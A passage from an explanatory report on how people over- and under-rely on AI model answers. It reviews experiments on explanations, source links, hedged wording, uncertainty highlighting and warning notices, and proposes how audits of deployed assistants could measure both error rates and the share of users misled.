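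Four of the suggestions were correct and four were hallucinations. The researchers took the hallucinations from 302 conversations, picking replies that sounded relevant but that the document didn't support. Four of the researchers then read the employees' final replies and judged whether any of the AI text had influenced them.

Employees used the suggestion 92% of the time when it was correct and 13% of the time when it was hallucinated. The difference was much bigger than in the LSAT experiment, probably because the document was on the screen and the instructions told employees to check the suggestion against it. The figures may exaggerate how well employees chose. A correct suggestion resembles what a careful employee would write from the document alone, so the raters may have counted some independent replies as use of the AI.

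Some employees who used hallucinated text copied it exactly, while others shortened it, changed a few words or added material from the document. In one task, the AI's suggestion wrongly allowed employees to use the corporate credit card to book a hotel for a personal trip. One employee kept that sentence in the reply and added the correct rule, which required a personal card. The reply contradicted itself, and the employee had neither simply accepted nor rejected the AI's advice. Checking only for the correct rule would have missed the wrong sentence.

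The researchers also recorded clicks on a button that copied the suggestion, which allows a direct comparison between logs and finished text.

| | Copy button used | Copy button not used |
|---|---|---|
| Raters found AI text in the reply | 97 | 45 |
| Raters found no AI text in the reply | 10 | 120 |

The button log missed 45 of the 142 replies that used AI text, or 32%. For example, one employee first wrote that they didn't have the information, then saw a wrong suggestion about benefits being reduced and closely paraphrased it in their reply without clicking the button. In ten other cases, employees copied the suggestion but didn't use it in the final reply.

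Ashktorab and colleagues also sorted employees into groups such as "overreliers" and "underreliers", but the group sizes don't fit the other results. They put 19 people in groups that had supposedly failed to use correct suggestions, but employees left only about 11 correct suggestions unused in total. The rates for individual replies are therefore more useful than the comparisons between groups.

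### Planted errors in summaries and travel plans

Liu and colleagues scored their 77 participants' finished work for the errors they had planted in GPT-4's answers. For the article summary and the trip plan, the formula was:

Overreliance = planted errors in the final work ÷ all planted errors

The chatbot's summary of an article about sneezing contained 11 errors. One replaced "particulates" with "cells" in a sentence about what sneezing flushes out. Someone who kept three of the 11 errors would score 3/11, or 27%. The travel answers contained 20 errors about Copenhagen, such as wrong admission prices, and GPT-4 checked which of them appeared in people's plans.

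This score is easy to understand, but it doesn't distinguish between correcting an error and leaving the subject out. Suppose one person writes a long summary, corrects eight errors and keeps three, while another writes two sentences, both based on wrong claims. The first person scores 3/11, or 27%, and the second scores 2/11, or 18%, so the second looks less reliant despite correcting nothing. Dividing instead by the number of wrong claims on subjects the person wrote about would avoid this.

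The researchers needed a different score for the quiz, in which participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the Moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without it. They measured the average distance between each ranking and an expert's, then calculated how much worse each person did with the chatbot. They rescaled this difference so that the smallest in the group became 0 and the largest 1. The score shows how someone compares with the group, but 0 doesn't necessarily mean no reliance. If differences ranged from −1 to 4, someone who did equally well with and without the chatbot would score 0.2.

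Liu and colleagues also used a browser extension to record clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses, to see whether they could recognise overreliance before participants finished their work. They split the records into 10- to 60-second segments and used software to group similar sequences. Of 154 groups, 54 had fairly consistent overreliance scores, and 18 of those had unusually high or low scores. The patterns below were the clearest, apart from the hesitation some of the most reliant participants showed before accepting misinformation.

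| Task | People who overrelied more | People who overrelied less |
|---|---|---|
| Trip plan | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Quiz | Went back to the chatbot for each ranking | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves |
| Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long blocks | Made small changes at particular places |
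| Summary and trip plan | No clear pattern at the start | Read the task carefully before using the chatbot |

The researchers describe these patterns as correlates and say that they have too little data to build a predictive model. They gave each short piece of a recording the person's score for the whole task, so the analysis doesn't show that an error entered the work during that piece. Some patterns came from only a few people. The time limit may also have caused some of the copying. Pasting a paragraph with a planted error is itself a way of retaining the error, so it is hardly an independent warning sign.

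### Realistic errors, real stakes and honest reports

Researchers plant errors so that they know exactly which claims are wrong and can show everyone the same ones. But a planted error may be easier or harder to notice than one a model makes on its own. Liu and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to defend its errors when participants questioned them, whereas an ordinary assistant might correct them or give a different explanation. Ashktorab's team avoided this problem by using real hallucinations, but it picked plausible ones and made half of the suggestions wrong, so its study doesn't show how often people would encounter such errors at work.

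Participants usually have little to lose from a wrong answer. Bo and colleagues paid participants $1.28 plus an average bonus of seven cents. Someone whose visa depends on the answer has more reason to check it, but may not if they are in a hurry. Of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 20 used members of the public or crowdworkers, and seven used a simulated AI. Liu and colleagues warned participants that they might earn less if they didn't use the chatbot and take the tasks seriously, which may have discouraged them from ignoring its answers.

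Incident reports cover cases with real stakes, but they can't be used to work out how often people overrely on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues had three LLMs classify 1,339 entries in a public database of AI incidents from 2015 to 2025. The number involving overreliance rose as AI use spread. But the database doesn't record how often people used AI without trouble, and someone who noticed an error in time probably had nothing to report.

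Asking people how much they rely on an AI is easy but not very accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, self-reported reliance accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how often people used the AI's explanations to decide. That was less than half the share it accounted for in how often they followed the AI's recommendations. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the system less.

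Logs don't depend on people's memory or honesty, but they don't record what people were thinking. A pause may mean that the traveller is comparing two processing times or doing something unrelated. Liu and colleagues tried asking participants to think aloud in early tests, but some stopped talking when unsupervised, and supervision made the task more demanding. They instead collected short written explanations afterwards, which were sometimes too vague to explain a particular action. Even together, the log and the final text may not show whether someone left out a wrong claim because they recognised the error or because they just didn't need the sentence.

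## What makes users rely on the right parts and reject the wrong ones?

A useful change to an assistant's answers makes people follow fewer of the wrong ones while still following the right ones. A change can also stop people from acting on errors just by making them ignore the assistant. The traveller would then avoid the wrong processing time but might also disregard the correct advice about the express service.

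### Explanations and links

For *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first watched 16 people use ChatGPT in June 2024. Each participant thought aloud while answering three questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants gave the same answer as ChatGPT's first reply in 33 of the 34 cases where that reply was right and in 9 of the 13 where it was wrong.

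Participants then tried the questions again with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT why its answer might be wrong. They changed only 3 of 47 answers, although their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Sources seemed to help more. Participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT's answer was wrong, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One participant had accepted a calculation that used the wrong size for a Go board and noticed the mistake only after looking at the sources.

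In August 2024 the researchers tested this with 308 US adults, who each answered eight questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. With each question, participants saw a prepared answer from a fictional LLM called Theta. Theta's answers were wrong half the time. Some were a single sentence, and others also had a paragraph of explanation, three links or both. Participants could open the links but were told not to search the web. The table shows how often they gave the same answer as Theta.

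| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In the top row, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot test got right, so the wrong answers usually sounded more plausible.

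Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Links on their own raised agreement with right answers by six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. The six-point rise could be due to chance, but the difference between the two effects was significant. So links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who had them still followed two thirds of the wrong answers. Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

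An explanation can still raise average accuracy. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have got 74% of the questions right with explanations and links, compared with 69% with links alone. With explanations, they would have accepted more of Theta's errors but also more of its correct answers, which would have been much more common. On these figures, links alone would lead to better decisions only if Theta were wrong more than about 43% of the time.

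### Why links can help and also mislead

In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust about as much when one of them was invalid as when all were valid. Kim and colleagues' results partly fit this. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, links made people less likely to agree with its answer, but they also raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.9 to 5.4 out of 7 and made the wrong answers seem better justified.

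The links also differed between the experiments. Kim and colleagues used real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, so someone who opened one could often find the right answer, which wasn't possible with Li and Aral's broken link.

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the questions right. People who saw links but didn't open any got 24% right, and people without links got 19.5%. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. Reading the pages also doesn't seem to explain the whole effect of links, since people who saw links but didn't open any still did better than people without them.

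Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. Good links therefore reassure nearly everyone but give evidence only to the minority who open them. A link to a page without the right information still reassures users but gives them no evidence, and Kim and colleagues warn that such links could do harm.

### Answers that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at only about half.

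Participants agreed with 70% of the contradictory answers, 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations, and about 73% of the wrong answers with no explanation. A contradiction therefore seems to cancel the persuasive effect of an explanation without making people much more careful than they would be with no explanation. The researchers didn't vary the contradictions, and all of them came from three questions, so something else about those questions may explain the difference.

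Seven in ten people accepted a short answer that contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions. This wouldn't help with the visa answer, because the three-week processing time doesn't conflict with anything else in it.

### Answers that begin "I'm not sure"

An assistant can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But*. In September 2023, they had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had written that July, of which four were right and four were wrong. All participants could search the web.

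For two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but". The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so they didn't indicate whether an answer was right. The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often people answered correctly.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
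|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, no hedges in the group | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Hedges improved people's accuracy when the AI was wrong by more than they reduced it when the AI was right, which is surprising because the hedges were random. The likely reason is that hedges led people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people reported searching the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A search will usually show whether an answer is right, at least on questions that the web answers well. The web seems to have answered these questions well, because people without AI nearly always searched and did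 well.

Overall, the plain-answer group got 64% of the questions right, the impersonal group 68% and the first-person group 73%. Only the first-person group did significantly better than the plain-answer group. People without AI got 74% right and were faster, so hedging mainly undid the harm from an assistant that was wrong half the time. The split between right and wrong answers also comes from an exploratory analysis.

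People were less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person (2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for plain answers). An assistant that hedged half of its answers at random would probably lose some users and lead others to ignore its hedges. Hedges should be more useful if they appear mainly when the model is likely to be wrong.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested hedges of this kind in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. According to UC Irvine (2025), 301 people judged the likelihood that LLM answers to 40 test questions were right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its ordinary explanations. In the next experiment, answers began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", depending on the model's internal confidence, a number the software can calculate but users don't normally see.

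The researchers measured two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Matching the wording to the model's confidence narrowed both gaps. People's confidence fell more for answers that were more likely to be wrong, which is better evidence of discrimination than a general fall in trust would be.

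But people in these experiments rated the answers without acting on them. People were also more confident in longer explanations, even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. If the visa answer included two more paragraphs about photographs and forms, the traveller might feel surer about the three weeks.

One hedge at the start of an answer also doesn't show which claim is doubtful. A traveller who reads "I'm not sure" before six claims about her visa might check the enquiry desk's closing time but not the processing time, which is the doubtful claim.

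### Colouring the doubtful figures

Highlighting can draw attention to a particular claim. Spatharioti and colleagues tested it in a second experiment, in which 120 people again chose between SUVs by cargo space and length, using a search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain text, another saw doubtful measurements highlighted in red and the rest in green, and a third saw only the red highlighting.

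The colours came from the probabilities that GPT-3 gave its tokens. A measurement such as 47.2 turned green if GPT-3 had given "47" a probability above 50%, and red otherwise. The software ignored the digits after the decimal point, except in numbers below 1.

All three groups did well on the first two choices, which were easy for the model. On the third, which involved the Toyota 4Runner, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 58% of those with both colours and 53% of those with red alone.

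Highlighting worked by making people ask more follow-up questions when checking was useful. Among people with highlighting who began by asking for a full comparison, 5 out of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second choice, when the answer was right, and 15 out of 31 did on the third, when it was often wrong. Of the 19 people with plain text who asked for full comparisons on both choices, only two asked a useful follow-up question, and all 19 got the second choice right and the third wrong. Highlighting did not significantly lower how reliable people thought the tool was.

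The experiment's conditions strongly favoured highlighting. The researchers had given GPT-3 the correct measurements for every query except the first query about the third choice. Errors therefore tended to appear in red, and people who asked again got correct figures. Even so, more than 40% of people who saw highlighting chose the wrong car.

In ordinary use, a model can give a wrong word a high probability, because token probability measures how likely the word is to come next rather than whether the claim is true. GPT-3.5's wrong figure for the 4Runner, for example, was a real measurement of that car with the seats up, so a model could easily give it a high probability and colour it green. Similarly, if an assistant has just retrieved an old consulate page that gives three weeks, "three" should get a high probability. The traveller would see the wrong figure in green and have even less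 reason to check it.

A correct claim can also turn red because the model could have worded it in several ways. If "about six weeks", "around six weeks" and "roughly six weeks" are equally likely, then "about", "around" and "roughly" each have a low probability, even if the model would give six weeks every time. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only numbers, which avoids much of this problem.

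Token probabilities don't necessarily match accuracy, and adjusting a model to suit people's preferences can make the mismatch worse. In one experiment, programmers benefited more from highlighting on code that people were likely to edit than on code with low token probabilities. A product could likewise mark claims that sources disagree about or that users often have to correct.

### Reminders, red words and missing conclusions

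Highlighting did worse in an experiment by Bo and colleagues, who compared ordinary GPT-4o advice with three alternatives. One added a sentence at the end reminding people to verify the advice. Another highlighted words in red if their probability was below about 37% and in pink if it was between about 37% and 61%. The third argued for an answer without stating it, so people had to work out the conclusion themselves.

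The table shows results for the law school test questions in cases where the advice conflicted with a participant's first answer. The last column gives the sensitivity calculated from these percentages, where 0 means people can't tell right advice from wrong.

| Advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
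| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Without a stated conclusion | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Highlighting reduced reliance on wrong advice by 18 points and reliance on right advice by 14. The second drop could be due to chance, but we would expect this pattern if highlighting mostly made people more cautious. People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw ordinary advice did.

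The results probably differ from the car experiment's because car buyers who saw a red measurement could ask for it again and get the correct one. The test-takers had only fixed advice, and a red word in the middle of an argument doesn't show which of five options is right.

Leaving out the conclusion also cut reliance on wrong advice, but it took people more time. When they estimated the number of beans in a jar, they had to do the last calculation themselves. The share of useful advice that changed their estimates fell from 91% to 67%, possibly because some people decided their own guess was good enough. Relative to the time they spent on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people with ordinary advice did.

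The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice followed, from 1.17 to 1.62. It also took people hardly any extra time, less than the other changes did. But the evidence is weak, because only one of 12 comparisons of this ratio across the two tasks showed a significant improvement (p = 0.04), and it could be a fluke. On the bean task, the reminder did not significantly improve the ratio.

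The reminder also seemed to affect people's confidence. On the test questions, people generally gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they chose correctly. With the reminder, people who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than those who followed correct advice. This could matter outside the laboratory, where people who doubt an answer can check it before acting.

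### Notices that an assistant can make mistakes

Many chatbots show a permanent warning below the conversation. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial of ChatGPT's version with 186 medical students. The students diagnosed three patients, then read an explanation attributed to ChatGPT of why the other possible diagnosis was correct. They changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one.

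The trial doesn't show whether warnings help people notice errors, because the researchers designed each case to fit both diagnoses. Warnings also had little room to work, since the students ignored most of the advice anyway, moving on average 15% of the way towards it, about half as far as people in earlier research on advice. The estimate is also imprecise, and warnings could have done anything from halving the odds of changing a diagnosis to more than doubling them.

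Liao and Sundar similarly found that a warning icon alone did not lower trust. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tried to lower people's trust in AI before showing them false information that an AI had written. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the false information.

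*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found a similar split with advice from an AI that told people what they wanted to hear. Labels describing this behaviour and its effects changed how people saw the AI, but none of the labels made people less susceptible to its advice. Flattery is a different problem from factual error, and it may work partly by making people feel understood, which a label doesn't change. Another of the researchers' explanations could apply to errors too. People readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them, so users can agree that chatbots make mistakes and still believe the answer they get.

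A general warning appears beside right and wrong answers alike, so it can help people tell them apart only by prompting them to check. Users who see it every day and rarely find an error may also learn to ignore it. Bo and colleagues call this alarm fatigue and suggest showing reminders only when errors are especially likely. They tested their own warning in a session of about ten minutes, so its effect might fade with daily use.

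Telling people where an assistant tends to fail looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people find errors and rely on it more appropriately in three areas. For the visa assistant, such a notice might read, "Processing times change often, so check this one on the consulate's website." Unlike a notice about mistakes in general, it identifies the decisive claim and a better source.

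### What extra caution costs

The experiments on links, hedges and highlighting used models from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers usually made about half of the answers wrong. This makes caution seem to have fewer drawbacks than it would with a more accurate assistant.

Suppose people disagree with an assistant 100 times, and its advice is correct in 95 of those cases. If they behave as Bo and colleagues' test-takers did, they will follow about 63 pieces of correct advice and three pieces of wrong advice when the text has no highlighting, and about 49 and two when it does. Highlighting therefore prevents about one mistake but makes people reject 13 or 14 more pieces of correct advice. That is worthwhile only if following wrong advice does about 15 times as much harm as rejecting correct advice.

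With half of the advice wrong, as in the experiment, highlighting would prevent nine mistakes for every seven pieces of good advice that people rejected. Highlighting can therefore look useful in a laboratory but do more harm than good in a product where errors are rarer. People might also behave differently when errors are rarer, so these numbers are only illustrative. Rejecting 15 pieces of good advice to prevent one mistake could still make sense when the advice is about a possible bleed around the brain.

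Caution does much less harm when it leads people to check an answer instead of rejecting it. In the car experiment, the participants who checked lost a little time and got the right figure. Good links and hedges also seem to have helped mainly by leading people to better information. The evidence that these changes help people tell right information from wrong is strongest when a reliable source is easy to reach. If the traveller sees a link to the consulate's current processing times beside the "three weeks", she can correct that figure in a minute or two and still use the advice about the express service.

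## What should an audit of a deployed assistant measure?

An audit of a deployed assistant tests the product people use, including its search tool and the provider's instructions to the model. Most published audits are output audits, which measure how often an assistant is wrong. To estimate how often its errors would make travellers miss their flights, for example, an auditor also needs to know how often people act on those errors.

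### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

One of the largest audits of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published in October 2025. In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, all EBU members, asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, including "Is Türkiye in the EU?" They rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

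The 45% includes problems other than false claims. Only 20% of the answers had a significant problem with accuracy, while 31% had one with sources, such as a link that didn't support the claim, and 14% lacked important context. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sources. The other three assistants had problems in 30–37%.

The choice of questions also affects the result. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war, but in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The journalists also told the assistants to use sources from the journalists' own broadcaster where possible, which most people don't do. Broadcasters have an interest in how assistants treat their work.

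The BBC had run a similar test earlier, and its figure for significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. According to the EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures in July 2026.

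Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews for The New York Times. It used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions from OpenAI. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the test covered 4,326 searches and that accuracy rose from 85% in October 2025 to 91% in February 2026, after Google changed the model. An overview that answered the question correctly counted as correct even if it also contained a false claim about something else.

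In the February test, 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported by their sources, and 9% were wrong, which leaves about 52% that were correct but not fully supported. Oumi found support for 67% of individual claims, whereas Xu and colleagues found it for 89%. Part of the difference is probably because Oumi compared each claim with the passages the links pointed to, while Xu's team used the full text of the cited pages.

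Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't represent what people search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three points of their SimpleQA results on a corrected version of the test. That addresses the errors, but not whether the questions represent what people search for. SimpleQA's makers also deliberately chose questions that at least one model had got wrong.

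Overviews did much worse on the health questions that Agnoli and colleagues submitted in September 2026. The overviews earned 54.2% of the accuracy points and 21.6% of the completeness points under criteria written by physicians. When the criteria included a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews contained one. The physicians wrote the criteria for conversations, in which an assistant can ask for missing details, so an overview probably couldn't earn every point.

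Assistants can also send shoppers to risky sites, such as fake versions of real shops. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three assistants where to buy products from about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky sites in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. The assistants recommended the risky site in 57% of these answers, showed it without comment in 34% and warned against it in 9%. Podqi didn't observe shoppers, so the test can't show how many would have entered their card details.

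### When a system doesn't give an answer

An audit also has to decide how to score an assistant that doesn't give a clear answer. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested nine Chinese-language systems from January to March 2026 on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from search logs. For search engines, they simulated a user who accepts the first clear answer in the results.

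All nine systems were right 73% to 79% of the time when they gave a clear answer. The ranking changed when the researchers counted the lack of a clear answer as an error. The table shows four of the systems, with the last column calculated from the researchers' figures.

| System | Right when it gave a clear answer | Right on all questions | No clear answer | Wrong on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
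| Baidu Search | 75.2% | 71.8% | 4.5% | 23.7% |
| Bing AI Overview | 74.3% | 61.3% | 17.5% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.2% | 55.3% | 24.4% | 20.3% |
| Qwen-Max | 78.9% | 33.7% | 57.3% | 9.0% |

Qwen-Max was the most accurate of the nine systems when it gave a clear answer, but it gave the fewest right answers overall, as well as the fewest wrong ones. Whether it was the best or the worst system depends on what people do when they don't get an answer. They may spend a few minutes looking the question up elsewhere, or they may guess and risk being wrong.

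Search engines were right more than 88% of the time when the correct answer was "yes" but only 32–45% of the time when it was "no", a difference that the average scores hide. The correct answer was "yes" for 69% of the questions, so a system that always answered "yes" would have scored 69%. An audit should therefore report accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" questions. The researchers tested Qwen-Max and the other LLMs without web search, so these models' scores may not match those of the chatbots people use.

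### From wrong answers to misled users

An error rate can be turned into an estimate of harm with one more number:

Share of users misled = rate of decisive errors × share of users who act on them

Suppose assistant A makes a decisive error in 10% of its answers and assistant B in 6%. A's users catch half of its errors, but B's users catch only a tenth.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
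| Answers with a decisive error | 10% | 6% |
| Errors that users catch | 50% | 10% |
| Users misled | 5% | 5.4% |

An output audit would rank B above A, although over a million answers B would mislead 54,000 users and A 50,000. B's users could be missing a larger share of errors because its errors are more plausible, or because they stopped checking when it was usually right. B would mislead fewer people than A if its users caught more than one error in six.

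A provider could make its product more accurate without reducing the share of people it misleads. In Oumi's test, the share of wrong overviews fell from 15% to 9% after an update. If users had acted on half of the wrong answers before the update and 83% after it, the share of people misled would have stayed at about 7.5%. The test can't show whether this happened, because it didn't involve users.

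Surveys of trust can't measure reliance, because trust is a poor guide to what people do with an answer. The EBU and BBC report cites a BBC finding that just over a third of UK adults say they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately, but that figure doesn't measure how many of them act on the summaries.

The share of users misled can also make an assistant look better than it is. Suppose A's users also reject 20% of its right answers, while B's users reject only 2%. Then 18% of A's users miss out on correct advice, compared with about 2% of B's. B would probably be the more useful assistant, even though it misleads slightly more people.

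### An audit in seven steps

An audit that measures both errors and their effects could work like this:

1. Sample questions that people really ask, in their own words.
2. Split each answer into claims, and list anything important that it leaves out.
3. Mark the claims on which the user's decision depends, then check which claims are wrong.
4. Randomly assign some people to use the live product and others to use ordinary search results for the same task.
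5. Score the decisions they make.
6. Report overreliance and underreliance separately.
7. Repeat the audit after each major model update.

For the visa assistant, the auditor would start with real questions about visas. Test questions that include every relevant detail could make the assistant seem more accurate than it is in practice, because people in the medical trial and *ChatBench* often left out details the model needed. A provider can draw questions from its own records. Outsiders can use trending searches, as Xu and colleagues did, but about half of those concerned sports. Auditors should also include extra questions on subjects where mistakes are costly, then weight the results by how often people ask each kind of question.

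The timing of an audit also matters. The news assistants did poorly on fast-moving stories, such as the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake. On 2 April 2026, the day of the Artemis II launch, Xu and colleagues got overviews for 32.1% of trending searches, compared with 13.7% over the whole study. An audit that samples only quiet weeks could miss the days when people see the most overviews.

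### Finding the claims that matter

Software can split thousands of answers into claims, but it leaves some out. Xu's team had two people check its work on 100 overviews. Of the 1,379 claims it had extracted, only 24 were faulty, for example because they combined two facts or made no sense on their own. But it had missed 273 facts, and 62 of the overviews had at least one missing. If the software leaves the incorrect processing time in the visa answer off its list of claims, the audit will score the answer as correct. A person should therefore check that the list includes every decisive claim.

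An audit could give important claims more weight, as the physicians' criteria do. For example, an answer to one health question could earn seven points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and an answer to another could lose eight for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. The physicians wrote 41,180 such criteria for the questions that Agnoli and colleagues used, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers. In a sample of 3,000 judgements, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with each other.

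Fixed point values can't reflect every user's plans. The auditor could ask users what they're trying to decide, then consider whether changing a claim would change the best choice. Two people should judge this independently, before they know which claims are wrong, because an error can seem more important once someone has found it.

Auditors can also rely too much on AI. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people try to make a shopping assistant fail, with and without help from other AI tools. With help, the average share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. But people often accepted the tools' judgements and draft reports with few changes. These percentages don't measure how often the assistant fails for ordinary shoppers, who aren't trying to make it fail.

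### Observing users

The auditor should save the exact answer each person sees, because Google can show different overviews for identical searches made seconds apart. Without this record, the auditor cannot tell whether a traveller who chose the wrong service followed the assistant's answer or went against it.

The search group is necessary because web pages can be wrong too. Suppose 5% of travellers using the assistant choose the wrong visa service because of its errors. That would be an improvement over search if 9% of people using search chose the wrong service, provided the assistant's users didn't make other mistakes. The Decoder points out that Oumi's test didn't address whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search.

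The auditor should then report four results:

- how many people who saw a decisive error acted on it
- how many people who saw a right answer rejected it
- how many people in each group made the right decision
- how long they took

A provider could otherwise improve the first result by scaring people away from the assistant.

An auditor who waits for errors to occur naturally would need about 48,000 users per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 5.4% of users being misled, at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring the assistant's error rate separately from the share of errors users catch would require much less data. About 720 answers per assistant would be enough to distinguish error rates of 10% and 6%. If the auditor then showed people real errors from those answers, about 20 users per assistant would be enough to distinguish catching half of the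 errors from catching a tenth.

However, such a small test gives only a rough estimate. If 10 out of 20 people catch A's errors, the true share could easily be between 30% and 70%, so A could be misleading between 3% and 7% of its users. The audit would show that A's users notice far more errors than B's, but not which assistant misleads more people. Auditors should publish the range and not rank the two assistants when the results are this close.

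### Testing again after an update

An update can improve one result and worsen another. In Oumi's test, the accuracy of Google's overviews rose, but so did the share of correct overviews that their sources did not fully support, from 37% to 56%. An auditor who repeated only the accuracy test would have missed the second change.

An audit should repeat some questions so that auditors can compare results over time, and include new, secret ones because a provider could otherwise tune its product to the test. The four industry practitioners whom Park and colleagues interviewed also wanted to know how much of the product an audit had covered and whether they could reproduce a failure after trying to fix it.

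Users may be slow to adjust when a model changes. People who learned to double-check an assistant last year might keep checking for a while after an update makes it more accurate, then gradually stop. A test in the week after the update would then underestimate how many errors they will eventually act on. The auditor could repeat the user test a few months later, even if the model hasn't changed since.

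### What only providers can see

Providers have records that outside auditors usually don't, including follow-up questions, clicks on sources and, if people write in the same product, edits to the assistant's text. But each of these records has more than one possible explanation.

| What the traveller does | Possible sign of | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes "three weeks" to "six weeks" | She found the error | She is adapting the text for a friend who is applying elsewhere |
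| Asks "Are you sure?" | She doubts the answer | She wants reassurance before acting on it |
| Opens the consulate's page | She is checking the processing time | She needs the application form |
| Asks nothing else | She believes the answer | She gave up and called the consulate |

An audit can still use records to correct what people say about their own behavior. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. OpenAI could count how many actually do, and for which kinds of answer.

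Published studies of real use have mostly not measured whether people act on wrong answers. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2025 study of ChatGPT use by Chatterji and colleagues as evidence that people consult LLMs about consequential decisions. But even if we know that people ask about their health, for example, we don't know whether they followed advice that was wrong.

Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%. People weren't more satisfied with their searches. Another study estimated that the overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. Fewer clicks could mean that people found the right answer faster or that they stopped checking wrong ones. To find out which, researchers would have to link the clicks to the accuracy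 of each answer and to what people did next.

Privacy makes those connections difficult. A conversation about a visa may include a passport number, and one about symptoms may reveal an illness. When Liu, Feng and colleagues used questions from search logs, they reported only combined results and did not try to identify anyone. This protects the people who asked, but combined results can't show whether the person who read "three weeks" later missed a flight.

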